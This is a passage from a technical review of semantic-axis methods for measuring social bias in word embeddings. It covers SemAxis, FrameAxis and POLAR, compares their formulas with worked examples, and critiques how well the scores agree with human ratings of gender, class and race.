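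Two other projects openly built on earlier ones. FrameAxis (2020), by the SemAxis researchers and a colleague, moved from scoring words to whole documents. Latent Semantic Scaling, which the political scientist Kohei Watanabe published in 2021, also scores documents by averaging the scores of their words. Each word's score comes from its cosines with positive and negative seed words, usually in an LSA-type embedding. Watanabe's software includes Turney and Littman's fourteen words as a built-in seed set, so the 2003 method remained in use in political text analysis, largely apart from the research on bias.

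### The formulas side by side

The table compares the main formulas. In each, p is a word from the first pole, n is a word from the second, and P and N are the average vectors of the two poles. The straight-line distance between two points is d. The last column uses the earlier invented example, in which *she* is (0.6, 0.8), *he* is (−0.6, 0.8) and *nurse* is (0.28, 0.96).

| Version | Who used it | Score of a word w | *Nurse* on she − he |
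|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of similarities | Turney and Littman (as sums), Caliskan and colleagues, Watanabe (rescaled) | mean of cos(w, p) − mean of cos(w, n) | 0.336 |
| Difference of pole averages | Schmidt, An and colleagues | cos(w, P − N) | 0.28 |
| Mean of pair differences | Kozlowski and colleagues; Grand and colleagues, with a dot product | cos(w, mean of p − n over all pairs) | 0.28 (dot product: 0.336) |
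| First principal component | Bolukbasi and colleagues | cos(w, g), where g is the main direction of the pair differences | 0.28 |
| Relative norm distance | Garg and colleagues | d(w, N) − d(w, P) | 0.537 |

The first two rows are closely related. With vectors of length 1 and a single word at each pole, as in the *nurse* example, the first score is the second multiplied by the length of the axis. The same holds for sets of pole words, because the mean of several dot products with w equals the dot product of w with their average. Writing a for the axis P − N,

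mean of cos(w, p) − mean of cos(w, n) = w · P − w · N = w · a = |a| × cos(w, a)

The length of the axis (1.2 for she − he) is the same for every word, so the two formulas rank words identically on any one axis. The length also cancels out of the WEAT's effect size, because it multiplies both the difference between the groups and the standard deviation. A WEAT therefore compares two groups' average positions on a semantic axis. Caliskan's formula for single words, however, can change the ranking, because it divides by a number that varies from word to word.

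Cosine and association difference can disagree when an analyst compares different axes. The axis between two pole words of length 1 has length √(2 − 2c), where c is their cosine. *She* and *he* in the example have a cosine of 0.28, so the gender axis is 1.2 long. Two pole words with a cosine of 0.92 would give an axis only 0.4 long. If *nurse* had a cosine of 0.5 with that shorter axis, its association difference would be 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. *Nurse* would then lean more strongly on the short axis by cosine (0.5 against 0.28) but more strongly on the gender axis by association difference (0.336 against 0.2).

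Comparisons between corpora have the same problem. If newer texts use *she* and *he* in more similar ways, the axis between them gets shorter. The association difference for *nurse* then shrinks even if its cosine with the axis stays at 0.28. A researcher could report falling bias using the association difference and no change using the cosine. Adding pole words can also shorten the axis, because their differences don't all point the same way and partly cancel.

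Neither formula is better overall. The cosine ignores how far apart the poles are, so it can give a large score even when the corpus barely distinguishes the two pole words. The association difference combines the word's position and the distance between the poles in one number. Reporting that distance along with the scores would let readers convert either score into the other.

With a single axis, POLAR's formula gives a third number, because it divides w · a by the squared length of the axis. For *nurse* this is 0.336 / 1.44, or 0.233. The ranking of words is again the same. With several axes, a word's coordinate on one of them also depends on the others, so it is no longer proportional to w · a.

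All of this assumes vectors of length 1, and not every paper mentions rescaling them. In An and colleagues' formula, a pole word with a longer vector has more influence on the average. Grand and colleagues describe the score as the dot product of a word's vector with the axis, so it grows with the length of the word's vector. On the she − he axis, a word with a cosine of 0.2 and a vector of length 2 would get a dot product of 0.48 and rank above *nurse*, which has 0.336.

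### When pairing matters

Kozlowski and colleagues built their gender axis by averaging differences such as man − woman and he − she. This average always equals the average of the words at one end minus the average of the words at the other, so it doesn't matter how the words are paired. Grand and colleagues averaged all nine differences between {large, big, huge} and {small, little, tiny}. Each word appears in three of the nine, so averaging the three words at each end and subtracting one average from the other would have given the same axis.

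Pairing does matter if the analyst rescales each difference to length 1 before averaging, or extracts a principal component. An invented example with two coordinates, one for gender and one for royalty, shows how much. Its vectors have different lengths to keep the numbers simple.

- woman = (1, 0) and man = (−1, 0)
- queen = (1, 3) and king = (−1, 2)

The natural pairs give the differences woman − man = (2, 0) and queen − king = (2, 1). The crossed pairs give woman − king = (2, −2) and queen − man = (2, 3). Both sets have the same mean, (2, 0.5), which points 14 degrees away from the pure gender direction.

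If each difference is first rescaled to length 1, the mean lies 13 degrees from the gender direction with the natural pairs and 6 degrees with the crossed ones. The choice of pairs affects the first principal component far more. It lies 15 degrees from the gender direction with the natural pairs, close to the mean, but 71 degrees away with the crossed pairs, where it mostly measures royalty.

The reason is that principal component analysis finds the direction that maximizes the sum of the squared projections of the differences. The royalty parts of the crossed pairs, −2 and 3, largely cancel in the mean, but their squares, 4 and 9, add up. The method of Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore needs carefully matched pairs, while an average does not. Squaring also gives longer differences more weight. Bolukbasi and colleagues rescaled every difference to length 1 in the chart that supports their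 choice of a single gender direction, but the formula for their algorithm doesn't include this step.

The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so the software may return g or −g, and the analyst has to check which end is female. Averaging avoids this because the order of subtraction fixes the sign.

### Garg's distances

Garg and colleagues measured how much closer a word lies to one group's average than to the other's. For a word vector of length 1, their score can be rewritten as

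d(w, N) − d(w, P) = ( 2 w · a + |N|² − |P|² ) / ( d(w, N) + d(w, P) )

The association difference, w · a, is still there, but two other things now affect the score.

The first is the sum of the distances in the denominator, which makes the score larger for words that are close to both poles. *Nurse*, at (0.28, 0.96), has an association difference of 0.336 and a distance score of 0.537. A word at (0.28, −0.96) has the same association difference, but its distance score is only 0.179 because it is far from both pronouns. The two measures can also rank words in opposite orders. A word at (0.5, −0.87) has a larger association difference than *nurse*, at 0.6, but a smaller distance score, at 0.33.

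Such cases seem to be rare in real embeddings. Garg's team compared its scores with a version based on similarity for eight combinations of embedding, word list and groups, and found correlations between 0.973 and 0.999. They call the alternative cosine similarity but leave out the division by length, reasoning that all vectors have length 1. The group averages are shorter than that, so they actually calculated the association difference, and their table directly compares the two formulas.

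The other influence is the term |N|² − |P|², which moves the zero point. An average of unit vectors gets shorter as the vectors spread out. Suppose the average of the women's words has length 0.7, the average of the men's words has length 0.6, and some occupation has a dot product of 0.1 with each. Its association difference is zero, but its distance score is −0.06, which suggests a lean towards men. This isn't negligible, since a score of −0.05 in Garg's data corresponded to an occupation with about 12% women.

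The high correlations don't rule out such a shift, because adding a constant to every score leaves a correlation unchanged. More reassuringly, occupations with equal numbers of women and men scored close to zero for gender. The spread within most of the groups' word lists also stayed fairly steady from decade to decade. For unit vectors, this spread determines the length of the average, so a drifting zero point is unlikely to have produced the trends over time.

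### Why researchers kept reinventing it

Timing explains some of the repetition, since the four teams of 2017 and 2018 must have been working in parallel and couldn't cite papers that hadn't come out yet. But the SemAxis paper doesn't cite the work of Bolukbasi's or Caliskan's team, though both had been public for almost two years by June 2018.

A better explanation is that each team compared itself with others who had the same aim. An and colleagues tested SemAxis against tools for building sentiment lexicons, and most of their references come from that field. Grand and colleagues wrote for psychologists who study concepts. The teams also used different terms. Turney and Littman's "paradigm words" are "group words" for Garg's team and "pole words" in SemAxis, and the axis itself is called a gender direction, a cultural dimension or a feature subspace. A search for one of these terms would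 probably miss most of the others. The calculation is also so simple that anyone who has seen king − man + woman could work it out in an afternoon, which takes less time than searching the literature of five disciplines.

The teams' different aims also changed what counted as a result. If *nurse* leans towards *she*, Bolukbasi's team sees a defect to repair, while Kozlowski's sees a fact about American culture. Grand's team took a match between an axis and human ratings to show that word statistics contain knowledge about the world. Each team could fairly present its finding as new even though it used an existing score.

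As a result, lessons from one version didn't reach the teams working on others. Turney and Littman showed in 2003 that poorly chosen pole words ruin the results, and An's team measured the same weakness again fifteen years later. Teams chose their own pole words and formulas, and of the papers from 2016 to 2018, only Garg's reports a systematic comparison between formulas, so the published numbers are hard to compare. A score of 0.08 means something different depending on whether it is a cosine, an association difference or a difference of distances.

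Repetition can also be useful, since a result is more credible when several teams reach it separately. But these teams were less independent than their reference lists suggest. Bolukbasi, Garg, Kozlowski, An and Mathew all used the same word2vec vectors, trained on Google News, for at least part of their work, so any peculiarity of those vectors could affect the results in all five papers.

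## What can be done with hundreds of axes at once? SemAxis, FrameAxis and POLAR

With a gender axis, an analyst can only find a bias they already thought to look for. Three methods published between 2018 and 2020 start from hundreds of pairs of opposites, so that an analyst can find which ones matter for a particular word or text. SemAxis scores words, FrameAxis scores whole texts, and POLAR rewrites a word's vector as a list of coordinates on all the axes. With so many axes, some will produce large scores by chance, and some will overlap with others.

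### SemAxis: 732 axes for comparing communities

An and colleagues started with every pair marked as antonyms in ConceptNet, a database of relations between concepts. They dropped entries that were not English or had more than one word. Where two pairs differed only by a synonym, such as empower–prohibit and empower–forbid, they kept one. Crowd workers then judged whether the words in each pair had opposite meanings, which removed entries such as 5–3 and have–has. The researchers also removed near-duplicates that ConceptNet doesn't list as such. For example, advisedly–accidentally and purposely–accidentally have a cosine of 0.51, above the limit of 0.4. After they excluded words missing from the Google News vectors, 732 pairs remained.

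An axis between two single words depends heavily on those words, so SemAxis averages each pole word's vector with those of its nearest neighbours in the embedding (ten in the paper's tests).

The finished axes overlap little on average, with a mean absolute cosine of 0.062, compared with about 0.046 for random directions in 300 dimensions. But a 300-dimensional space can have at most 300 linearly independent directions, so at least 432 of the axes are exact linear combinations of the others.

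An and colleagues wanted to compare Reddit forums, but a single forum often has too little text to train good vectors. Vectors trained only on r/SandersForPresident, a forum for supporters of Bernie Sanders, scored 42.1% on a standard analogy test, and those trained only on r/The_Donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump, scored 59.8%. The researchers therefore trained a background embedding on 20 million comments from 200 popular forums, which scored 67.9%, and then continued training it on the text of one forum at a time.

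The extra training has to run long enough to change the general Reddit meanings but stop before it erases knowledge that the small forum's text can't replace. An and colleagues stopped when accuracy on the analogy test had fallen by a set amount and the axis scores of the forum's 1,000 most frequent words had almost stopped changing. For the Sanders forum, this took about ten passes through the text. Each forum then has its own embedding, so a word's score can differ between forums.

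In the two political forums, *immigration* and *minorities* scored as more positive among Trump supporters than among Sanders supporters, while *black*, *latino* and *hispanic* scored as more negative. An and colleagues found the first result surprising and read the comments. Trump supporters often wrote that they agreed with or supported a ban on immigration. These approving words had apparently moved *immigration* towards the good end of the axis, although the writers opposed immigration. On the disrespect–respect axis, most of the minority groups leaned further towards disrespect among Trump supporters.

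The researchers checked this result because it was unexpected. They accepted other results because those matched expectations, such as the finding that *evolution* and *science* were more "unholy" in r/Christianity than in r/atheism. The same kind of error could have produced an expected result, and nobody would have looked for it.

SemAxis can also rank all 732 axes for a single word. In r/AskWomen, *men* leaned more towards vanishing, established, uncluttered and unapologetic than in r/AskMen, and less towards systematic, monogamous and vulnerable. An and colleagues thought this matched common gender stereotypes. Some of it does, but no obvious stereotype links men with being uncluttered. Any word has a list of top axes, even if the list is meaningless. A random direction in 300 dimensions would have a cosine of roughly 0.19 with the closest of 732 random axes, and SemAxis has no test for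 separating accidental matches from real ones. For research on bias, such a list is useful mainly as a source of hypotheses to check against the text.

### Does success on sentiment carry over?

An and colleagues tested only one axis quantitatively, the one between positive and negative words. They used AUC, the percentage chance that a randomly chosen positive word scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 50. On standard English, SemAxis scored 92.2, compared with 91.0 for Densifier, which learns a transformation of the vectors from labelled words, and 88.4 for SentProp, which spreads labels through a network of similar words. On Twitter vocabulary, the three methods scored 90.0, 88.5 and 85.0. These are strong results for a method that needs only a subtraction and a cosine. SemAxis did less well at ranking words by how positive they are. Its Kendall correlation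 with human ratings was 0.48 for standard English, which was still the highest of the methods tested.

The researchers then argued that the result "can be generalized to other axes" because they had built the sentiment axis from pole words like any other, but this doesn't hold even for their own experiment. The test used ten positive and ten negative words that earlier researchers had selected by hand, including *lovely*, *excellent*, *horrible* and *disgusting*. The 732 axes come from single antonym pairs that a program expands with neighbouring words. When An and colleagues built sentiment axes that way, the average AUC was almost 12 points lower.

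The argument also assumes that text reflects every pair of opposites equally well. Erk and Apidianaki (2024), in *Adjusting Interpretable Dimensions in Embedding Space with Human Judgments*, measured how often axes for many properties put two things in the same order as people did, where guessing gives about 0.5. Gender axes scored 0.87 for first names and 0.85 for professions, but other axes did no better than guessing on the speed of sports (0.46), the cost of clothing (0.48) and the intelligence of animals (0.48). The average over properties was 0.64 with GloVe vectors, while ranking the words by frequency alone gave 0.58.

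Joseph and Morgan (2020), in *When do Word Embeddings Accurately Reflect Surveys on our Beliefs about People?*, found similar variation for beliefs about kinds of people, such as nurses, judges and thugs. They compared survey ratings with axis scores from twelve embeddings and several of the published formulas. The correlation averaged 0.32, and it depended more on which belief they measured than on how they measured it. Axes worked best where survey ratings of different kinds of people were furthest apart. A sentiment axis would therefore do well, especially in a test whose words were already sorted into positive and negative.

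An and colleagues acknowledge at the end of their paper that testing many axes would have been better. Later results show that an axis with a plausible name can be no better than guessing, and that a good result on sentiment doesn't rule this out.

### FrameAxis: scoring a whole text

A newspaper can influence its readers by emphasising one side of an issue, for example by writing about poverty as a failure of individuals or of policy. Researchers call this framing. In *FrameAxis*, Kwak, An and colleagues (2020) set out to detect it with semantic axes, which they call microframes. They collected 1,828 pairs of opposite adjectives from WordNet and kept the 1,621 for which they had GloVe vectors. Each pole is a single word, without the expansion step that three of the same researchers had added to SemAxis to make its axes more reliable.

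FrameAxis first gives every word w in a text its ordinary axis score c(w), the cosine between the word and the axis. If n(w) is the number of times the word occurs, the text's microframe bias is

bias = Σ n(w) c(w) / Σ n(w)

which is the average score of its words. The microframe intensity is

intensity = Σ n(w) (c(w) − B)² / Σ n(w)

where B is the bias of the whole collection to which the text belongs. Intensity is therefore high when many words lie far from the collection's average, on either side.

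Suppose B is zero on the happy–sad axis. A letter about a wedding and a funeral contains four words with scores of 0.4, 0.4, −0.4 and −0.4, and an instruction manual contains four with scores of 0.05, 0.05, −0.05 and −0.05. Both texts have a bias of zero, but the letter's intensity is 0.16 and the manual's is 0.0025.

A text that mixes happy and sad words can score zero, as can a text with neither, but the mixed text has a higher intensity. A single word equally close to both poles also scores zero, but it adds nothing to the intensity, just like a word unrelated to either.

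To find out which axes matter for a text, Kwak and colleagues compared it with 1,000 random samples of the same size from the whole collection. They counted an axis as significant if the text's bias or intensity on it lay outside the range that covers 95% of the samples. They then ranked the significant axes by how far the text was from the samples' average. With 1,621 axes, about 81 would pass by chance even if the text were no different from the rest of the collection, and they don't mention correcting for this. Ranking by the size of the difference helps, because chance differences are usually small when the text is long.

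The first test used restaurant reviews that people had already labelled by sentiment (positive or negative) and topic (food, service, price or ambience). The axes with the highest intensity mostly suited the topic, such as hospitable–inhospitable for service and cheap–expensive for price, though pointless–pointed also came up for price. When the researchers ranked all 1,621 axes by how well they separated positive from negative reviews, good–bad came first or second in almost every category, with an average rank of 1.5. Irreligious–religious, which ought to do badly on restaurant reviews, had an average rank of 1,299.

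In a second test, crowd workers chose which of two lists better described a kind of review, such as positive reviews of service. One list held the ten axes that FrameAxis ranked highest, and the other held ten random axes. The workers picked the FrameAxis list 87.5% of the time for bias and 75.0% for intensity, where guessing would give 50%. Only 15 workers judged each kind of review. The lowest result, 60% for the intensity of positive reviews about ambience, therefore reflects the choices of nine workers and could easily be chance.

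The better result is also easier to achieve than it sounds, because the lists in the bias test showed in bold the end of each axis towards which the reviews leaned. A worker looking for a description of positive reviews could pick the list with more favourable words in bold, without considering the individual axes. The test supports FrameAxis as a way to recover the general tone of a set of reviews, but it gives much less evidence about whether any one axis is right.

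### The trouble with "food"

In the GloVe vectors, *food* has a cosine of 0.43 with *savory* and 0.16 with *unsavory*. FrameAxis therefore scores every mention of *food* as slightly appetising, even in a complaint. A single word usually has little effect on an average, but food reviews use this one constantly. This would not distort a comparison between positive and negative food reviews if both used *food* equally often, but it would distort a comparison between food reviews and the whole collection, because reviews of service and price mention food less.

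Kwak and colleagues fixed this by hand, replacing *food*, *service*, *price* and *ambience* with a placeholder that the program skips. For other cases, they suggest listing the words that contribute most to a text's bias, removing any that should be neutral, and repeating the calculation until no such words remain near the top. This list is one of the most useful parts of FrameAxis because it shows exactly where a score comes from, but the analyst still has to decide which words should be neutral.

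That decision is harder when the subject is social bias. *Immigrant* has a cosine of 0.46 with *illegal* and 0.36 with *legal*. If the researcher keeps the word, every text about immigrants leans towards illegality, even those that defend them. Removing it discards an association that many bias researchers would want to study. Removal is better for comparing texts, because the association comes from the web pages GloVe was trained on, not from the text being scored.

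SemAxis can detect that two communities use the same word differently, because it trains a separate embedding for each community. FrameAxis, as Kwak and colleagues used it, gives a word the same score in every text, so two texts can differ in measured bias only because of which words they contain and how often.

They applied it to 50,073 headlines from 572 liberal and conservative news outlets. As one would expect, conservative outlets' headlines about immigration had higher intensity on the axis illegal–legal and leaned further towards *illegal*, largely because they used that word more. The individual headline furthest towards *legal* was "Why Trump's Immigration Order is Legal and Constitutional", from the conservative *National Review*. The one furthest towards *illegal* was "U.S. to Stop Deporting Some Illegal Immigrants", a *Wall Street Journal* report on a more lenient policy. Both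 scores correctly reflect the headlines' vocabulary, but a reader who took them for the outlets' views of immigrants would get those views backwards.

Averaging words also discards grammar. FrameAxis placed the review "There was no ambience" nearer to *beautiful* than to *ugly*. When Kwak and colleagues compared whole sentences instead, using a model that produces one vector per sentence, the review was more similar to "ambience is ugly" (0.62) than to "ambience is beautiful" (0.32). But a sentence vector no longer shows how much each word contributed.

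FrameAxis can use all 1,621 axes, as *Characterizing partisan political narrative frameworks about COVID-19 on Twitter* did, or only a few. *Moral Framing and Ideological Bias of News* (Mokhberian, Abeliuk and colleagues, 2020) used six, based on a psychological theory of moral concerns such as care against harm and fairness against cheating. Bias and intensity on the six axes gave twelve numbers per tweet. A classifier used these to predict, with an average accuracy of 81.8%, which concerns human readers had marked in each tweet. With 768 numbers from BERT instead, accuracy was 82.2%.

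The near tie is less impressive than it looks because Mokhberian and colleagues compared both results with a weak baseline of 70.5%, which comes from guessing at random in proportion to how common each label is. Most labels are rare, so always giving the more common answer would have been right about 80% of the time, as estimated from the published baselines. The scores did better at telling liberal from conservative headlines, with 69% accuracy for immigration and 66% for elections, where always giving the more common answer would have been right less than 60% of the time. Scores on a few moral axes carry some information about an outlet's politics, but far too little to classify a single headline reliably.

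### POLAR: coordinates in place of projections

SemAxis and FrameAxis score each axis as if the others didn't exist. Mathew and colleagues designed POLAR to use them jointly. They wanted to replace the 300 numbers in a word vector, which mean nothing to a reader, with numbers that have names such as cold–hot and hard–soft. They took 1,468 antonym pairs from two existing datasets and subtracted the vectors in each pair to get the axes a₁, a₂ and so on. POLAR then looks for weights x₁, x₂, … that rebuild the word's vector w from the axes:

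x₁a₁ + x₂a₂ + … = w

These weights are the word's POLAR coordinates. They are not projections in the way that axis scores are, although the paper describes the step as projecting words into a new space.

An invented two-dimensional example shows the difference between cosines and POLAR coordinates. Suppose the caring–uncaring axis is (1, 0), the she–he axis is (0.8, 0.6), and *nurse* is (1, 0). All three vectors have length 1. The cosine of *nurse* is 1 with the caring–uncaring axis and 0.8 with the she–he axis. But *nurse* equals 1 times the caring–uncaring axis plus 0 times the she–he axis, so its POLAR coordinates are 1 and 0.

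The gender score of 0.8 arises entirely because the two axes overlap. POLAR assigns this overlap to the caring axis, as a regression can assign one variable's effect to another variable correlated with it. The coordinates are useful for finding out whether *nurse* has any link with women beyond its link with caring. But if people stereotype women as caring, the overlap is part of the bias, and the coordinates would show no gender bias for *nurse*.

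The two methods can place a word on opposite sides of the same axis. A word at (0.6, 0.8) has a cosine of 0.6 with the caring axis and 0.96 with the gender axis, but its POLAR coordinates on those axes are −0.47 and 1.33. Projection therefore places the word on the *caring* side, while POLAR places it on the *uncaring* side. This happens because 1.33 times the gender axis already contains more of the caring direction than the word does, and the negative coordinate subtracts the excess.

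### Why another axis changes every score

Adding a third axis, young–old, at (0, 1) changes all the POLAR coordinates but not the projections of *nurse* onto the first two axes. The projection of *nurse* onto the new axis is 0 because the two are at right angles.

| Scores for *nurse* | caring–uncaring | she–he | young–old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projections | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| POLAR with two axes | 1 | 0 | – |
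| POLAR with three axes | 0.68 | 0.40 | −0.24 |

Three axes in two dimensions can rebuild the same vector in infinitely many ways. The weights 1, 0 and 0 would still work. POLAR uses a calculation called the Moore–Penrose pseudo-inverse, which picks the solution whose squared weights have the smallest sum. For 0.68, 0.40 and −0.24 that sum is 0.68, while for 1, 0 and 0 it is 1. (With fewer axes than dimensions there is usually no exact solution, and the pseudo-inverse gives the weights that come closest to the original vector.)

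In the example, adding an axis for age gave *nurse* a gender score of 0.40, although the text and the word vectors stayed the same. The same thing happens with 1,468 axes in 300 dimensions. When the axes cover the whole space, applying the pseudo-inverse is equivalent to transforming the word's vector and then taking its dot product with each axis. In the example, the transformed vector is (0.68, −0.24), and its dot product with the gender axis is 0.40. The transformation shrinks directions in which many axes point, so a word's gender coordinate depends on how many other pairs in the list run parallel to gender. Two researchers with the same embedding and the same gender axis can therefore get different gender scores for the same word if they use different lists of antonyms.

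Mathew and colleagues mention measuring bias as a possible use of POLAR and give one preliminary result. *Nurse* scores −3.834 on the man–women axis, which they interpret as a strong link with women. The score can't be a cosine, because cosines never fall below −1. They give no scores for other occupations, so readers can't judge whether this one is large.

POLAR also tested three ways to select a smaller set of axes: at random, by how widely words spread along them, and by how little they overlap. All three performed similarly except with few axes, where random selection did worse. The rule for avoiding overlap is flawed as printed, because it picks the axis with the lowest average dot product with those already chosen, even when that value is negative. After good–bad, it would therefore prefer awful–great, which measures nearly the same thing in reverse, to an axis at right angles.

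### The breakdown near 300 axes

POLAR works with 200 axes and with 1,468, but not with about 300, the number of dimensions in the original vectors, because small changes in a word's vector then cause large changes in its POLAR coordinates. The same thing happens in two dimensions with two nearly parallel axes, (1, 0) and (1, 0.01). To rebuild a word at (1, 0.1), POLAR needs weights of −9 and 10, which almost cancel, and these weights are the word's coordinates. If the word moves by 0.01 to (1, 0.11), the weights become −10 and 11, so each coordinate changes by 1.

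Such cancelling combinations are less likely to be needed when there are far fewer axes than dimensions. With about 300 axes, the axes barely span the space, and POLAR can reach some directions only through small differences between large, opposed weights. With 1,468, there are many axes close to any given direction, so moderate weights are enough. Mathew and colleagues attribute the problem to the axes' loss of linear independence, but this can't be the whole explanation, because 1,468 axes in 300 dimensions are never linearly independent and don't cause it. They call the problem a minor inconvenience and leave the region around 300 out of their graphs.

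### Do the coordinates mean what their names suggest?

Mathew and colleagues first tested whether programs could use POLAR coordinates in place of the original vectors. On eight tasks, including sorting news articles and recognising the sentiment of sentences, accuracy changed little. With word2vec vectors, accuracy fell most on analogies, from 0.740 to 0.704, and rose most on telling Christian from atheist articles, from 0.812 to 0.849. On word similarity tests, POLAR improved GloVe's results on seven of nine datasets but lowered word2vec's on eight.

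They concluded that POLAR makes vectors interpretable without much loss of performance. The small loss is almost guaranteed by the method. If 1,468 axes can rebuild each original vector exactly, the coordinates contain all the information in the vector, whatever the axes are called. Axes made from randomly paired words would probably have passed the same test, but the researchers did not try them. The results on these tasks therefore can't show that a coordinate called cold–hot has anything to do with temperature.

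The test with human judges is more relevant. For each of 100 words, three people saw ten axes in random order and picked the five that best described the word. Five were the axes with the largest POLAR coordinates, and the other five came at random from the bottom half of the ranking. The axis that the judges chose most often was among POLAR's five for 0.876 of the words, against 0.5 by chance. Agreement on further choices was weaker:

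| Judges' top choices | All among POLAR's five | By chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.876 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 0.420 | 0.083 |
| 4 | 0.222 | 0.023 |
| 5 | 0.086 | 0.005 |

The decline is partly because every choice has to match, and the figure expected by chance falls even faster. But the judges also agreed with one another on only 2.4 of the five axes on average, so there may be no correct answer beyond the second or third axis.

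The test has a more serious gap for measuring bias. It ranked axes by the absolute size of the coordinate, so it measured whether an axis was relevant to a word but not which end the word was nearer to. An axis such as man–woman could pass the test for *nurse* even if the coordinate had the wrong sign. A bias score has to show which end is nearer, and the two-dimensional example shows that a POLAR coordinate can have the opposite sign from the projection.

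### Two chosen axes

POLAR is easier to interpret with a few axes chosen in advance from a theory. Fraser, Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko (2021), in *Understanding and Countering Stereotypes*, used it with only two, warmth and competence. Psychologists have found that many stereotypes place a group high on one and low on the other, such as the belief that older people are kind but incapable. Since *friendly* and *intelligent* are both compliments, the two axes are likely to share a good–bad component, much as Osgood's factors overlapped when people rated political concepts. Computing a word's coordinates on both axes jointly is a reasonable way to separate them, and because the two axes are fixed, nobody can change the scores by adding more.

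Fraser and colleagues averaged the vectors of dozens of words at each pole and tested the resulting axes on 3,159 other words that a psychological lexicon marks as high or low in warmth or competence. With the best fastText vectors, 85.0% of the words fell on the correct side for warmth and 85.8% for competence. With the Google News vectors, only 72.6% did for competence. This test checks direction, which the judges' test of POLAR did not.

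They then placed 24 groups of people on the two axes. For each group, they averaged the vectors of words that crowd workers had supplied as stereotypes, because the vector for the group's name could carry biases of its own. This is the same precaution as removing *immigrant* before scoring a text about immigrants. Two thirds of the groups landed in the quadrant that earlier surveys predicted. *Arab* was one of the exceptions. The surveys predicted cold and incompetent, but it came out as cold and competent, perhaps because words such as *dangerous* and *violent* suggest an ability to act. That explanation is plausible, but Fraser and colleagues came up with it only after seeing the result.

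Other researchers have since used the same two axes. *A Stereotype Content Analysis on Color-related Social Bias* (2025) uses them to score the output of models that process both images and text, and *Profiling Bias in LLMs* (2024) uses them with SensePOLAR, a version of POLAR for contextual embeddings. Fraser and colleagues did not run their tests with ordinary projections onto these axes, so it is unclear how much of their accuracy came from the joint coordinates and how much from well-chosen pole words.

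## Do axis scores agree with what people say and with social facts?

Axis scores agree closely with people's ratings for gender, moderately for social class and unevenly for race. They also correlate with the share of women in different occupations, though less closely than with what people believe about those occupations. How closely the scores agree depends on the embedding and the words tested, so success with one axis is weak evidence that another will work.

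### Ratings of 59 everyday things

In 2016 and 2017, Kozlowski and colleagues paid 398 people in the United States, recruited through the online job site Amazon Mechanical Turk, to rate 59 items (occupations, foods, clothes, vehicles, music genres, sports and first names). Each item was rated from 0 to 100 on three scales: working class to upper class, feminine to masculine, and white to African American. The researchers weighted the answers to match the US population by sex, race and education, then correlated the average ratings with axis scores from three embeddings.

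| Embedding | Gender | Class | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google News (word2vec) | 0.88 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Common Crawl web pages (GloVe) | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Google Books, 2000–2012 (word2vec) | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.27 |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation the two measures have in common. That share is 77% for gender in Google News, about a third for class, and only 7% for race in Google Books.

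These figures come from the version published in 2019. The 2018 preprint by Kozlowski and colleagues reported almost the same results for gender, but correlations from 0.40 to 0.60 for class and from 0.17 to 0.70 for race. The sample was the same size in both versions. One difference was the pole words, since the published version used 42 pairs for class and the preprint used eight.

Individual ratings varied only slightly more for class and race (average standard deviation 23.1) than for gender (20.8), so disagreement among people can't explain much of why class and race do worse, although the preprint suggests it as a possible reason. The figure for race in Google Books is low because the researchers had converted the text to lower case, which removed the pairs *Black*–*White* and *Blacks*–*Whites*, and because *black* and *white* are also colours. They considered the result too weak to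 rely on and left race out of their historical analysis.

Kozlowski and colleagues argue that flaws in the survey can only make the agreement look weaker than it is. This is true of random error, but a viewpoint that the raters share with the writers of the text can make the agreement look stronger. Only about 26 of the 398 respondents were African American, so even after weighting, the race scale mostly reflects the views of other Americans.

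### Easy and hard words

The agreement probably looks stronger because the researchers picked words that they expected to differ widely on the three scales. For example, they took first names from lists of those that best predict whether a Californian is Black or white.

To see why this matters, suppose that an axis score equals the human rating plus a random error. If s is the standard deviation of the ratings across the test words and e is that of the errors, the correlation is

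r = s / √(s² + e²)

With e = 1, the correlation is 0.89 for widely spread words (s = 2) and 0.45 for similar words (s = 0.5), even though the axis is equally accurate in both cases. A correlation from hand-picked words therefore doesn't carry over to ordinary vocabulary, where most words lean only slightly.

A few extreme words can also produce most of a correlation. In an invented example, 51 of 59 words have axis scores that are unrelated to their ratings, and those ratings have a standard deviation of 5. The other eight words are first names, four at each end of the axis. Their ratings are 32 points from the middle, and their axis scores are three standard deviations from it, measured by the spread of the other 51 words' scores. The correlation across all 59 words is 0.71.

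Within each group of things, Kozlowski and colleagues took every pair whose ratings differed significantly and checked whether the Google News axis put the two in the same order. Random guessing would get the order right half the time.

| Correct order | Gender | Class | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| First names | 95.2% | 77.3% | 94.7% |
| Occupations | 93.6% | 60.9% | 51.5% |
| Foods | 88.2% | 93.8% | 68.8% |
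| Sports | 87.9% | 96.3% | 90.0% |
| Vehicles | 82.4% | 94.1% | 87.5% |
| Clothes | 74.4% | 90.0% | 55.0% |
| Music genres | 72.2% | 88.9% | 100% |

The gender axis works in every group, so first names alone don't explain its high correlation. The race axis works for names, music, sports and vehicles but is close to chance for clothes and occupations. Clothes had little variation to detect, since their race ratings had a standard deviation of only 4.7, compared with 32.5 for first names.

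The result for occupations matters more because researchers often use occupations to study bias. Of the three embeddings, Google News had the highest correlation for race, 0.75, but its race scores still didn't predict which of two occupations people consider whiter. Its class scores were little better at predicting which of two occupations people consider higher class. The survey gives good support for ranking occupations by gender but almost none for ranking them by race.

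### Beyond gender, class and race

Kozlowski and colleagues also tested a much wider range of meanings. In 1958 the psychologists Jenkins, Russell and Suci published 30 college students' ratings of 360 common words on 20 of Osgood's scales, such as hard–soft and good–bad. Kozlowski's team built the same 20 axes in an embedding of books from the 1950s and scored 349 of the words.

All 20 correlations were positive and statistically significant, but with 349 words, a correlation of about 0.14 is enough to reach the study's significance threshold. Six axes had correlations above 0.60, including kind–cruel, good–bad, beautiful–ugly and true–false. Correlations were generally lower on axes where the students' ratings varied less, such as rounded–angular, where they rated most words near the middle of the scale.

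This matches Joseph and Morgan's finding that axes work best for beliefs on which survey ratings are furthest apart. Across their seventeen dimensions of meaning, axis scores agreed with the surveys much better for gender than for race. The formula above suggests that this pattern is partly arithmetic, since the same amount of error reduces agreement more when the ratings are close together. Whatever the cause, the scores are least dependable for detecting subtle stereotypes.

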